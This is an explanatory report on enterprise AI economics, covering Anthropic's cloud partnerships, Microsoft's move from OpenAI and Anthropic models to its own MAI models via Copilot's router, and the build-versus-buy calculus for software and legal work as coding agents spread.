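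Anthropic's lead may also have narrowed since. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter growth at 45% over three months, which he considers slow by its standards. He thinks it struggled relative to OpenAI, and cites disappointing models, a strong competitor in GPT-6 Astra, and the dispute over data retention. Some people also claim that companies use less AI in the summer.

In the confidential version of the filing, Anthropic presented its cloud partners as an advantage because their sales teams reach customers on a scale no single organization could easily copy. But it also warned that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and make computing capacity harder to get. The partners can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, which might influence how much capacity they give it and how actively they promote Claude. At the end of 2025, two of these partners, Amazon and Google,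 were also collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

The partners also have good reasons to help. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes Amazon and Google are expected to hold after Anthropic sells shares. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. Amazon can gain from a sale of Claude through its fee, the computing Anthropic rents from it, and the value of its Anthropic shares. It would lose some of these gains if it pushed customers toward its own models.

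### Which models and applications companies use

Surveys can show how many companies use a vendor, but usually not how much they use it. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey of 100 executives in January 2026, 78% of companies had OpenAI's models in production, meaning in actual use and not just in tests. Anthropic was at 44%, or just over 63% including tests. Wang and colleagues report similar results from about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies tracked by the data firm Yipit, with OpenAI at around 85% and Anthropic near 55%. Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in OpenAI, so the agreement with another data set is useful, though the firm also chose which data to publish.

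These percentages add up to more than 100 because companies use several vendors. In the survey, 81% were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. A company that adds Claude usually keeps using GPT. Shares of spending do add up to 100%, and OpenAI's was about 56%.

The vendors also led in different kinds of work. OpenAI was ahead in general chatbots, internal knowledge and customer support, which companies tended to adopt first. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. Google was strong in most areas except coding. Coding uses many tokens, which helps explain how Anthropic earned so much from fewer companies. The survey also left out AI coding startups, some of which spend heavily on Claude. Two customers, unnamed in the filing, each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

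Spending seems to have grown far faster than the executives expected. Their companies spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models, and the executives predicted that this would rise by about 65% in 2026. Anthropic's first-half revenue rose 1,300%, and Fortune 500 spending on Bedrock rose nearly sevenfold. These figures cover different groups of customers, and Anthropic started from a small base. Still, with growth this fast, a vendor's share of spending measured in January could be badly out of date by December.

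Among the companies surveyed, Microsoft led in applications for both office chat (Microsoft 365 Copilot) and coding (GitHub Copilot), although ChatGPT had closed much of the gap in chat. Microsoft was weakest in the underlying models, where OpenAI led. These rankings can overlap because Microsoft 365 Copilot runs largely on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a single employee's question can count as use of a Microsoft application in one ranking and an OpenAI model in another.

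### Copilot seats, daily use and preference

A company can buy Copilot for every employee even if few of them use it, and employees who use it every day may prefer another tool. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, about 3% of the more than 450 million people with business subscriptions to its office software. It gave no updated total for users in October. Millward lists the figures it did give, which mostly show growth.

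| What Microsoft reported in October 2026 | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of paid seats for the E7 bundle | Licenses bought | How many of those employees open Copilot |
| Customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats up more than eightfold in a year | Large purchases | The number of such customers, and how many seats sit idle |
| Daily users up nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year | Regular use | The number of users |
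| User satisfaction up nearly 20% in a quarter | Opinions of people who use it | Whether they have tried a competing product |

The growth in daily users is the most encouraging of these figures for Microsoft. Large companies may buy seats because of a discount, but employees have little reason to keep opening an assistant that doesn't help. However, a fivefold increase could mean a rise from one million users to five million or from five million to 25 million. The number of customers using Copilot's pay-by-use credits also rose by more than 75% in the quarter. Paying extra for credits is better evidence that customers value Copilot than buying seats in a bundle.

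Copilot has increased sales of Microsoft's office software much less than AI has increased sales of Azure. Revenue from the business version of Microsoft 365 in the cloud, including Copilot seats, grew 18% in the quarter, partly because of higher license prices since July.

The evidence on preference is thinner and less favorable. In an earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey, software developers gave Microsoft's Copilot a net promoter score 48 points lower after trying Cursor, a competing coding tool from a startup. The score is based on how likely people say they are to recommend a product, on a scale from 0 to 10. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below.

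Andreessen Horowitz has invested in the company that makes Cursor. The comparison also covered programmers, who can often install and test a new tool in an afternoon. An accountant whose files are all in Microsoft 365 might give a different answer. Still, the result shows why satisfaction among people who know only Copilot doesn't reliably predict what they would choose, given a choice. It may also explain how GitHub Copilot could be used by the most large companies while Anthropic's models led in software development.

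## Whether cloud providers will replace their partners' models with their own

When Microsoft began switching some Copilot features to its own models in July 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most of Copilot's work. All three big cloud providers can choose between a partner's model and an in-house one for each job their own software does. If they always chose the in-house model, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some very large customers.

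### When an in-house model is cheaper

A provider that uses a partner's model usually pays a fee for each use, while the partner pays for training. If the provider trains its own model, it pays for training up front, then only for the chips and power that each answer needs. Training also takes up chips that the provider could have rented out. In a June interview, which 卜 summarized in Chinese in *微软CEO深度访谈*, Nadella said Microsoft had turned down "easy money" from new AI labs that wanted to rent its chips. It kept the capacity for its cloud customers, its own applications and its own research.

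Suppose a provider's office software does three jobs, and a small in-house model for any one of them costs $20 million a year to train, test and update. The in-house model is a little worse than the partner's, and each extra bad answer costs the provider money because users try again, complain or eventually cancel. All the numbers are invented.

| Job | Uses a year | Partner's fee per use | Own running cost per use | Cost of extra bad answers per use | Net saving per use | Yearly result after the $20 million |
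|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize an email | 10 billion | 0.5¢ | 0.1¢ | 0.1¢ | 0.3¢ | $10 million gain |
| Write a spreadsheet formula | 1 billion | 3¢ | 1¢ | 0.5¢ | 1.5¢ | $5 million loss |
| Build a financial model from a folder of documents | 10 million | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.00 | –$0.50 | $25 million loss |

The in-house model pays for itself when

n(p − c − b) > F,

where n is the number of uses, p the partner's fee, c the running cost, b the cost of extra bad answers and F the yearly fixed cost. Email summaries should move at once. Formulas should move when use passes about 1.3 billion a year. The financial models lose money at any volume, and more use makes the loss bigger, so they should stay with the partner until the in-house model improves.

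Counting queries can make the partner's position look worse than it is. In this example, the partner starts with $100 million a year in fees. When the cloud provider moves email summaries to its own model, the partner loses 91% of its queries but only half of its fees.

Nadella made a similar argument in an essay in early December, advising companies to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before choosing a model (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*). The advice is sensible, and it also suits Microsoft, whose own models are cheaper and less capable than the best ones.

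### Microsoft's move to its own models

In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Microsoft's Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, according to The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. Parekh (2026) relays the rest in *Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’*. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, which he says was "heresy" at the time because Microsoft could use OpenAI's at no extra cost. He persuaded CEO Satya Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at the math in Excel and made better-looking slides. Microsoft brought Anthropic's models into Office that September.

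Microsoft released early models of its own, called MAI, in August 2025, but its contract with OpenAI barred it from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of work. A new agreement in October 2025 removed that restriction. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, credits the new agreement with freeing Microsoft to build competing models.

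At its Build conference in June 2026, Microsoft showed seven MAI models for reasoning, coding, images, transcription and voice. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, as mid-sized. It uses 35 billion parameters at a time and can take in 256,000 tokens, or about 190,000 words. In blind tests of coding, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

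A month later, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in some features. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that "tens of thousands of prompts" in programs such as Excel and Outlook now went to MAI models, and gave cost as the reason. Stan adds another reason, data residency (rules about where a customer's data may go). Wheatley points out that Copilot handles many millions of prompts a week. If it handled 10 million and Microsoft had moved 50,000 of them, that would be half a percent. *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic*, a French report from the same month, named Copilot Chat and PowerPoint as next.

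Microsoft (2026) gave more detail on its earnings call at the end of July:

- In Excel, a small coding model called MAI-Code-1-Flash gave quality comparable to GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks" at significantly lower cost.
- In Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales and finance, an MAI voice model cut the cost of AI chips by 89%.
- In PowerPoint, an MAI image model cut it by up to 84%.
- In GitHub Copilot, developers accepted more of the code that MAI-Code-1-Flash wrote, and the median use of tokens fell by 10%.

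These are mostly narrow or frequent jobs, as we would expect from the example. Microsoft also chose which results to announce. The GitHub result could partly reflect who used the model and for what, because developers accept simple edits more readily and a small, fast model may get more of them.

In November, Microsoft released seven more models. Its sales pitch centered on cost per task, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026). Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) says that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price.

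Whether 98% is good enough depends on what a failure costs. If GPT-6.1 Sol completed 90 coding tasks out of 100, MAI Code 2 would complete about 88. At $1 a task for Sol and 40 cents for MAI Code 2, using MAI Code 2 would save $60 but leave about two more tasks failed. MAI Code 2 would be the better choice only if each extra failure cost less than about $30, which might pay for 20 minutes of an engineer's time.

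Cybersecurity fits the pattern less well. Microsoft AI reports that its small model MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Finding flaws in software is hard, but it is specialized, and a program can often check the result, which probably helps a small model compete. Which tasks move first to providers' own models may depend as much on how narrow and checkable the tasks are as on how easy they are.

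Microsoft's leaders have given different accounts of how good their best models are. In October, its AI chief told staff that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*). In late November, Nadella said that Microsoft's models were deliberately three to six months behind the competition. He considers this acceptable as long as they need only 5% to 20% of the computing power of the most capable models, according to Monitor's *Microsoft* (2026), a Slovenian report. The two men may have been talking about different models. Nadella's account is more believable because he admits a weakness in public and what he says fits the comparison with Opus 4.6.

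If the lag stayed that long, cloud providers would never finish replacing their partners' models. A provider might move a job that only the best models could do in January to its own model by summer, but by then OpenAI and Anthropic would be selling models that could do harder jobs.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have published the share of Copilot queries that its own models now answer. The best recent evidence is Parekh's mid-October report that Microsoft was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year to power Copilot. Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats in July, which would bring in $10.8 billion a year at the $30 monthly list price. Many customers pay less, so the payments to Anthropic could easily equal a fifth of seat revenue. Copilot's default "agent mode", which works through longer tasks in Office, also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Partners' models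 therefore probably still handled most of the demanding work this fall, even if Microsoft's own models had taken over the simple queries.

Microsoft has different reasons for replacing each partner. Anthropic charges for every use, while Microsoft pays only for the computing when it runs OpenAI's models. As OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's during 2026, Lamanna moved more of agent mode's work to OpenAI, which saved Microsoft money without any new model of its own. In the example above, suppose the only cost of using the partner's model is running it, at half the listed fee. Moving the email summaries in-house would then save only $5 million a year, well short of the $20 million fixed cost.

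But while Microsoft is short of chips, even a partner's model that it gets for free has a cost, because it could rent the chips running that model to customers. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in July that customers wanted more computing than Microsoft could supply, and that it quickly sold any capacity it freed. If a small MAI model does a job with a tenth of the chips that GPT needs, Microsoft can rent out the other nine-tenths.

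### How a router makes the change invisible

Most Copilot users would not notice if Microsoft changed the model behind their answers. Millward reports that 90% of Copilot queries in October went through "auto mode", a model router that sends each task to one of several models according to quality, speed and cost.

When an employee asks Copilot to shorten an email, Microsoft's router first estimates how difficult the request is. Parekh says the router uses an in-house language model for this and picks the cheapest model that can do the job without a loss of quality. The email request might go to an MAI model, while a request to reconcile two sets of accounts goes to GPT or Claude. Both answers appear in the same Copilot window. When a better MAI model arrives, Microsoft can take some of Anthropic's traffic away overnight by changing the router's settings, without any customer deciding to leave.

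The 90% is the share of the work that Microsoft can move without anyone else's permission, not the share that its own models do.

Nadella presents routers as a protection for customers, because models compete for every prompt and customers aren't tied to any one of them. Routers do offer some protection, since a company with one could have sent its work to another model when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. However, a company that uses Microsoft's tools to keep its memory and context separate from the model can easily leave OpenAI or Anthropic but may find it harder to leave Microsoft.

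Microsoft also has a conflict of interest, because Copilot's auto mode chooses among competing models and Microsoft owns one of them. On a flat-rate Copilot subscription, Microsoft keeps the savings from choosing a cheaper model, at least until the next price change. If that model is slightly worse at a task, the user has little to compare its answer with. Companies can check for this by running the same test questions every month in auto mode and on a model they have chosen. When companies pay by the credit, the price of a job depends partly on the model, so they may get some of the savings.

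A more ambitious system, Copilot Fusion, appears to combine several models. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, reports Microsoft's claim that Fusion matches the quality of the best models up to 40% faster and at up to 77% lower cost. These are best-case figures, and a typical saving would be more useful to a buyer.

### Amazon and Google

A cloud provider can move work in its own applications to its own models, but on a model platform the customer chooses the model. If a bank has built its assistant on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon can't switch it to another model without telling the bank. Microsoft has a great deal of office work it can move to its own models. Amazon has much less because it has no office suite, so it has to persuade customers to choose its Nova models.

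Amazon introduced its Nova models in December 2024 and said they cost at least 75% less than the best models of similar ability on Bedrock. It has since marketed them mainly on price and speed, while offering them alongside Claude and now GPT. Bedrock's prompt router, which Amazon made generally available in 2025, chose only between models of the same family, such as a large and a small Claude, so it did not move customers from Claude to Nova. Amazon itself chooses the models for Alexa+, its consumer voice assistant, and has used both Nova and Claude.

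Amazon can bring work in-house more cheaply by keeping a partner's model and running it on Amazon's own chips. Anthropic trains and runs Claude partly on Amazon's Trainium chips. Jassy told analysts in October that running on its own chips gives AWS "structural cost advantages", according to Millward. Customers still get Claude and Anthropic still gets paid, while Amazon takes business from Nvidia. Microsoft does some of this too, running both OpenAI's models and MAI models on its Maia 200 chip, which it says delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in its data centers.

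Google hardly needs to replace a partner, because its applications have used its own models from the start. It is also best placed to handle the fixed cost of developing a model, because it spreads the cost of Gemini over its search engine, phones, office software and cloud customers. Each additional use of Gemini adds only the cost of computing.

Google still sells Claude because customers want it, especially for coding. If Google stopped selling it, a software team that preferred Claude could get it from Amazon or Microsoft and might move its data there too. Because Anthropic rents computing from Google, Google also earns some money from Claude when customers buy it elsewhere.

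### Six to eight models

Millward reports that Jassy forecast six to eight leading models, which he said could handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years. Jassy said different models would stand out in reasoning, coding, visual tasks, speed and cost, and many customers would use several in one application.

Amazon would do very well if six models could do nearly everything. Bedrock sells models from many developers, and they would have to compete on price. There would also be room for Amazon's own Nova models, which need only to be good enough for ordinary work. Amazon would do much less well if one model were clearly superior, because its owner could demand better terms from every cloud provider.

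Jassy's historical example doesn't really support him. He said people once expected Google's TensorFlow to become the dominant software for building AI, and now PyTorch is much bigger. That shows an early leader can lose, but the field moved from one dominant product to another rather than settling into six or eight.

Customers' behavior is better evidence. Most companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey were already using or testing several model families, and Microsoft reported in July that the number of customers building with models from more than one provider had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Using several models is also cheap once a company has a platform and a set of tests. The strongest reason for doubt is the cost of training, which could rise until only three or four firms can afford to keep developing frontier models.

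The prediction seems likely to be right about ordinary work, where firms that trail by a few months can still compete. It is less useful for judging how spending will be divided, because the remaining 5% of workloads could be the most valuable. In the example of the three office jobs, fewer than one use in a thousand supplied a fifth of the partner's revenue.

### What ties clouds and developers together

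In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud providers received shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue, and in some cases the right to be consulted or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud. Staff warned that such agreements could make it harder for other firms to get computing power and skilled workers, make it harder for the developers to switch clouds, and give the providers sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. Staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

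At the time of the report, Microsoft was the only big cloud provider selling OpenAI's models, but that exclusivity has since weakened a great deal. The October 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, but kept OpenAI's API exclusive to Azure. A further change in April 2026 lets OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, though they normally reach Azure first. Amazon and Google have since added OpenAI's models.

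The investments and computing commitments, by contrast, have become much larger.

| Cloud and developer | Shareholding or investment | Computing the developer has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, agreed in February 2026 | $138 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7% expected after Anthropic's share sale | At least $110 billion through April 2036 |
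| Google and Anthropic | 13.7% expected after the share sale | Part of roughly $160 billion for Google and Microsoft |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 | $30 billion, agreed in November 2025 |

The commitments bind the developers more than the clouds, since nothing in the published terms obliges Microsoft to keep using Claude in Copilot.

Owning shares in a partner gives a cloud provider some reason not to replace that partner's models. If Amazon took $1 of yearly sales from Anthropic, and investors valued Anthropic at 20 times its yearly sales, Anthropic would be worth $20 less and Amazon's 14.7% stake about $2.90 less. Amazon would suffer that loss once, while the extra sales could recur every year. Microsoft has a smaller stake in Anthropic, but it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on the investment in one quarter, which is more than the $2 billion minimum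 that Parekh reports for a year of payments.

A stronger reason for Microsoft not to hurt OpenAI is that OpenAI is its largest customer. LeMagIT's *Routage dynamique, SLM, Puces Maia* (2026) puts OpenAI at 30% of Azure's revenue. OpenAI also accounts for a large part of Microsoft's contracted backlog. If MAI models took so much business from OpenAI that OpenAI could not pay for the computing it has ordered, Microsoft could lose far more than it saved. Replacing GPT inside Copilot carries little of this risk, since Microsoft pays no fee for GPT there, but winning over companies that now buy directly from OpenAI carries much more.

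The revenue share also reduces Microsoft's incentive to replace OpenAI's models. OpenAI pays Microsoft part of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. Since April, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by selling OpenAI's models itself, so it has little to gain by moving a Foundry customer from GPT to MAI unless MAI needs much less computing. Microsoft is more likely to try to replace Claude. But its license to OpenAI's models runs only through 2032, and without its own models it would have nothing to fall back on when negotiating the next license.

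## The economics of building or buying

A cloud provider deciding whether to replace a partner's model with its own compares the yearly cost of maintaining its own model with the saving on each use. Its customers can make the same comparison for any software they rent, such as an assistant or a complaints tracker. Economists have studied such choices since the 1930s, and their explanations are still useful now that a coding agent can write a simple business program in days.

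### Why companies make anything themselves

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Ronald Coase (1937) observed that a worker moves from one department to another "because he is ordered to do so", not in response to prices, which economists of the time described as coordinating the whole economy. He argued that firms exist because buying on the market has its own costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. It also can't predict exactly what it will want from a supplier years ahead, so a long contract can only set general limits and leave the details for later. Coase thought this mattered more for services than for goods.

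A bank can order 500 laptops with a short contract, but it can't list every change it will want in its AI assistant for staff over the next three years. If the bank employs the engineers who work on the assistant, it doesn't have to specify those changes in advance.

Coase's idea was hard to test. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Oliver Williamson (2009) complained that people could explain any arrangement after the fact by pointing to some cost of using the market. He wanted to predict which work a firm would do itself, and his main predictor was asset specificity, the value an investment loses if its owner has to use it for something else.

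Suppose the bank hires a vendor to connect its assistant to an old accounts system that no other bank uses. Five vendors may bid for the contract. Two years later, only the winner understands the system, and it can't sell that knowledge to anyone else, so the bank and the vendor depend on each other. This works well until a regulator changes the rules on joint accounts. The contract doesn't cover the change, and the vendor asks $200,000 for a week's work. A bank with its own engineers could have told them to make the change.

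The problem arises only when the investment is specialized and the future is uncertain. If the connection were standard, the bank could hire another vendor, and if nothing ever changed, the original contract would be enough. According to David Klotz's *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), Williamson's earlier work added frequency, though the Nobel lecture lists complexity instead. Frequency matters because an in-house team costs money even when it has nothing to do. A bank can keep engineers busy if it changes its assistant every week, but probably not if it changes it once a year.

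Williamson also explained why firms don't make everything. A vendor keeps whatever it saves, but a department that saves money may get a smaller budget. Managers could promise to treat the department like an independent business and intervene only when it helps, but they control the accounts and nobody can hold them to the promise. Williamson placed hybrids, such as long-term contracts with safeguards for both sides, between buying on the market and making in-house.

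He counted more than 800 tests of the theory by 2006 and described the results as broadly supportive. Klotz cites a 2009 review of 191 articles on information technology outsourcing, in which specialized investment, strategic importance and uncertainty were the most consistent predictors of whether companies outsourced.

All of this evidence predates coding agents, which could strengthen or weaken the argument for building. They could make building cheaper, but they could also make buying safer, because the vendor can no longer charge $200,000 to change the connection to the old accounts system if an agent can rebuild it for $10,000.

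The resource-based view of the firm, which the management scholar Jay Barney set out in 1991, gives a different reason to build. A company gets a lasting advantage from resources that are valuable, rare, and hard to copy or replace. On this view, it should keep these in-house even if an outsider would do the work for less. A bank might write its own software for pricing loans but rent its software for expense claims, which doesn't affect customers' choice of bank.

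Klotz points out that if every bank can cheaply build its own loan-pricing program using agents, having one is no longer rare. He thinks the advantage then shifts to skill in directing agents and checking their work, which takes a company years to develop. A 1995 study he cites similarly found that, with earlier technology, competitors could usually copy a firm's software but had more trouble copying its ability to manage that software.

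### The break-even volume

These theories explain why the cost of buying is more than the price on the invoice. For a particular program, a company can start with a simpler calculation. Let F be the yearly fixed cost of an in-house build, including a share of the original development cost. Let p be the outside price per user, c the in-house cost per user and q the number of users. Building costs F + cq a year and buying costs pq. Building is cheaper when

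F + cq < pq, or q(p − c) > F.

If p is greater than c, the two options cost the same at

q* = F/(p − c).

If p is equal to c or lower, building never pays, however many users there are.

With F at $400,000, p at $900 and c at $100, the break-even volume is 500 users. If AI halves F, it falls to 250. But if the vendor then cuts its price to $500, it goes back up to 500. A company with 300 users would see these yearly costs:

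| Situation | Break-even volume | Cost of building | Cost of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 500 users | $430,000 | $270,000 |
| AI halves the fixed cost | 250 users | $230,000 | $270,000 |
| The vendor also cuts its price to $500 | 500 users | $230,000 | $150,000 |

AI can therefore make both options cheaper and leave the choice unchanged. The company ends up buying, as it did at the start, but it saves $120,000 a year because it could credibly threaten to build. The threshold stays the same whenever F and the gap between p and c shrink by the same percentage, and in this example both halved.

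The vendor may not be able to afford a price cut of $400 per user. If it has 30,000 users and the same fixed cost of $400,000, or about $13 per user, halving that cost saves it less than $7 per user. The rest of the price cut would have to come out of its profits or its spending on sales and support. A company that builds for 300 people would save about $667 per user by halving the same cost.

Klotz expects vendors to spend most of their savings on new features instead of cutting prices. If the features were worth $400 a year to each user, they would affect the choice the same way a price cut would. If users didn't want them, the threshold would stay at 250.

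The formula leaves out switching costs and assumes the two products are equally good. The resource-based view adds V, the yearly value of having something competitors lack, so that building pays when q(p − c) + V > F. Before AI, the company with 300 users should have built only if V was more than $160,000. For most internal tools, V is probably close to zero, and it is negative if the in-house version is worse.

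### Lawyers as a test case

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) applies the same formula to legal work. Here q is the amount of a recurring kind of work, and F is the yearly cost of keeping the necessary knowledge and oversight in-house. Law is a useful case because large companies both employ lawyers and hire law firms, and public data show where lawyers work.

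One study used the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to count privately employed lawyers in 42 states from 2010 to 2024, excluding 2020. It classed lawyers as in-house if their employer was outside the legal industry. In 2010, 22.8% of these lawyers worked in-house. By 2019 the figure was 28.7%, and after that it barely changed, reaching 29.0% in 2024. Most of the shift to in-house lawyers therefore happened before ChatGPT was released.

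Within states, in-house employment relative to law-firm employment was about 4% higher in 2024 than in 2019, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Across 19 industries, those that used more AI did not hire more in-house lawyers. The measure of AI use covers the whole business, however, so it may not reflect how legal departments used AI.

Individuals, by contrast, have increasingly gone to court without lawyers. Excluding prisoners' petitions, the share of civil cases in 89 federal court districts in which someone appeared without a lawyer averaged 10.7% from 2005 to 2022 and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Zhang and colleagues used prisoners' petitions as a comparison group because about 90% of them already involved people without lawyers. Relative to that group, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points from 2022 to 2025, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends.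 It rose most in cases where someone has to write a complaint from scratch. In civil rights cases, for example, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 26% to 38%, while in intellectual property cases it hardly changed.

Fixed costs may explain part of the contrast. Someone who files a single lawsuit doesn't have to maintain a legal department, so help with the writing lowers the cost immediately. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides also grew, by 21% from 2022 to 2025, which suggests that many people who represented themselves would not otherwise have sued. Companies may likewise use coding agents to write many programs they would never have rented, so vendors would lose no revenue from them.

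The employment figures are good evidence that companies had not hired many more lawyers to take work in-house by 2024. They are much weaker evidence about whether the work moved, because ten in-house lawyers with AI might take over work from a law firm without the company hiring an eleventh. The employment data also end in 2024, which may be too early to show a change. The estimated increase in the courts was only 1.5 points in fiscal 2024 and 6.6 a year later, so court records ending in 2024 would also have shown little. The study did not measure F, p or c for any company, so it illustrates the formula without testing it.

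Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI was not yet reliable enough to replace outside lawyers. On a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, the best model fully completed about 25% of tasks in October 2026, up from about 7% in May, so this explanation may not hold for long. All three authors work for micro1, which publishes three other legal benchmarks they cite. Because micro1 sells difficult tests, it has some interest in showing that models still fail them. The court and employment figures don't depend on those tests.

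Companies could also hire a cheaper law firm. Revenue at the 100 largest US firms grew 13% in 2025, although billable hours at 50 of them rose only 0.1%. Their rates rose about 9%. Hours at midsize firms grew roughly 5% in the second half of the year. Standard rates were above $1,000 an hour at the top firms and about $600 elsewhere. Clients were moving routine work to cheaper firms, as they had been before generative AI.

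The expensive firms raised their prices as this work left, which Zhang and colleagues show can be the most profitable response. The same could happen with software. Suppose a vendor must charge everyone the same price and can serve another user at no cost. It has 100 users whose employers would pay up to $900 each and 100 whose employers would pay up to $500. The vendor charges $500, because that earns $100,000, while $900 would earn only $90,000.

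Then half of the price-sensitive users move to in-house software. The vendor would now earn $75,000 at a price of $500 but still $90,000 at $900, so it raises the price and loses the other 50 users. A company that can't build its own replacement could pay more because others built theirs. The law-firm figures fit this account, though average rates would also rise if the top firms did less of the routine work they bill at lower rates.

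### Which software to build

Klotz, who teaches at the Media University in Stuttgart, wrote his analysis in May 2026, after an index of American software stocks had fallen about 25% in one quarter. Investors feared that companies would use AI agents to build the software they had been renting. Klotz argues that this fear is overstated for most kinds of business software. He reasons from existing theories and published findings and has no new data on what companies did, so the importance he gives each factor is a matter of judgment.

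He considers seven factors. Four of them shift toward building, though not equally for every program:

- **Cost:** agents make the first version much cheaper, which matters most for simple programs.
- **Differentiation:** more of the programs that could set a company apart become affordable.
- **Specificity:** an agent can fit software to unusual requirements, provided that someone can state them clearly.
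- **Lock-in:** the company owns its code and controls its data, although it now depends on a supplier of models.

The fifth factor, time to market, depends on the product. Agents help most with new kinds of software that no vendor sells yet. In older categories, a vendor may have spent many years adding features and integrations that a new program would lack.

Quality and compliance still favor buying in regulated industries. Vendors there have certificates and audit records, while a company that writes its own software is fully responsible when that software fails. The last factor, organizational capability, is a minimum requirement. Klotz thinks a company without people who can direct agents and check their output shouldn't build, even if every other factor favors building.

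From these factors he derives advice for four types of application.

| Type | Examples | Needs specific to the company | Compliance burden | Klotz's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity utilities | Internal tools, simple dashboards | Low | Low | Build by default |
| Differentiating custom applications | Customer-facing features, the company's own analytics | High | Low to medium | Consider building first |
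| Regulated standard applications | Health records, financial reporting | Low | High | Buy from a certified vendor |
| Mission-critical systems of record | Core banking, main accounting systems | Medium to high | High | Buy the core, perhaps build extensions |

The advice on differentiating applications is the most convincing, because Williamson's theory and the resource-based view both support it. The advice on commodity utilities is more doubtful. Williamson's reasoning implies that a company should usually buy generic products, and a tool that is easy to build is often cheap to rent. If a dashboard rents for $60 per user a year and an in-house version costs $10 per user plus $20,000 in fixed costs, building breaks even at 400 users. A firm with 100 employees should keep renting, even if an agent could write a copy quickly.

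Klotz expects companies to replace parts of a vendor's product more often than the whole thing. A bank might keep its core banking system and build its own screens for branch staff. That seems more realistic than rewriting the core, but the new screens would still get their data through the vendor's interfaces. The vendor can change the terms for using those interfaces, as SAP's restrictions on outside agents show.

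### Costs after the first version

According to an old rule, 60% to 80% of what a company spends on a piece of software goes to running, fixing, extending and eventually retiring it after development. Klotz takes the rule from books published in 1980, 1981 and 2002, and notes that some estimates are as low as 40%. He uses the rule to argue that investors were looking at the smaller part of the cost.

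This argument is strong if agents only write the first version. Suppose the $400,000 fixed cost in the earlier example consists of $100,000 a year for development and $300,000 (75%) for everything afterward. The outside price is still $900, and the in-house cost per user is still $100.

| What agents change | Development | Later costs | F | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | 500 users |
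| Development costs 80% less | $20,000 | $300,000 | $320,000 | 400 users |
| Later costs also fall by half | $20,000 | $150,000 | $170,000 | 213 users |

If development makes up a quarter of the total cost, cutting it by 80% lowers the total by only 20%. Later costs then make up 94% of the total, even though maintenance has not become more expensive. A high share of later costs is therefore not an argument against building. The decision depends on how much the later work costs in dollars and whether agents can do it too.

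Klotz accepts that agents can do some of this work, including monitoring, routine repairs and repeat testing. The best-known benchmark he cites, SWE-bench Verified, consists mostly of repairing real problems that people reported in existing open-source programs. The best agents solved about 80% of them by early 2026, compared with 14% for an early agent in 2024. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training and partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw raises agents' scores and the second lowers them, so the 80% is only a rough guide. The improvement is still large enough to make a rule from 1980 a poor forecast.

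Security is harder to judge. Klotz cites a 2024 study in which more than 62% of programs written by language models had exploitable weaknesses, but those models are now at least two years old. He also warns that agents may leave inconsistent and repetitive code that becomes expensive to change, but he gives no measurements of how often this happens.

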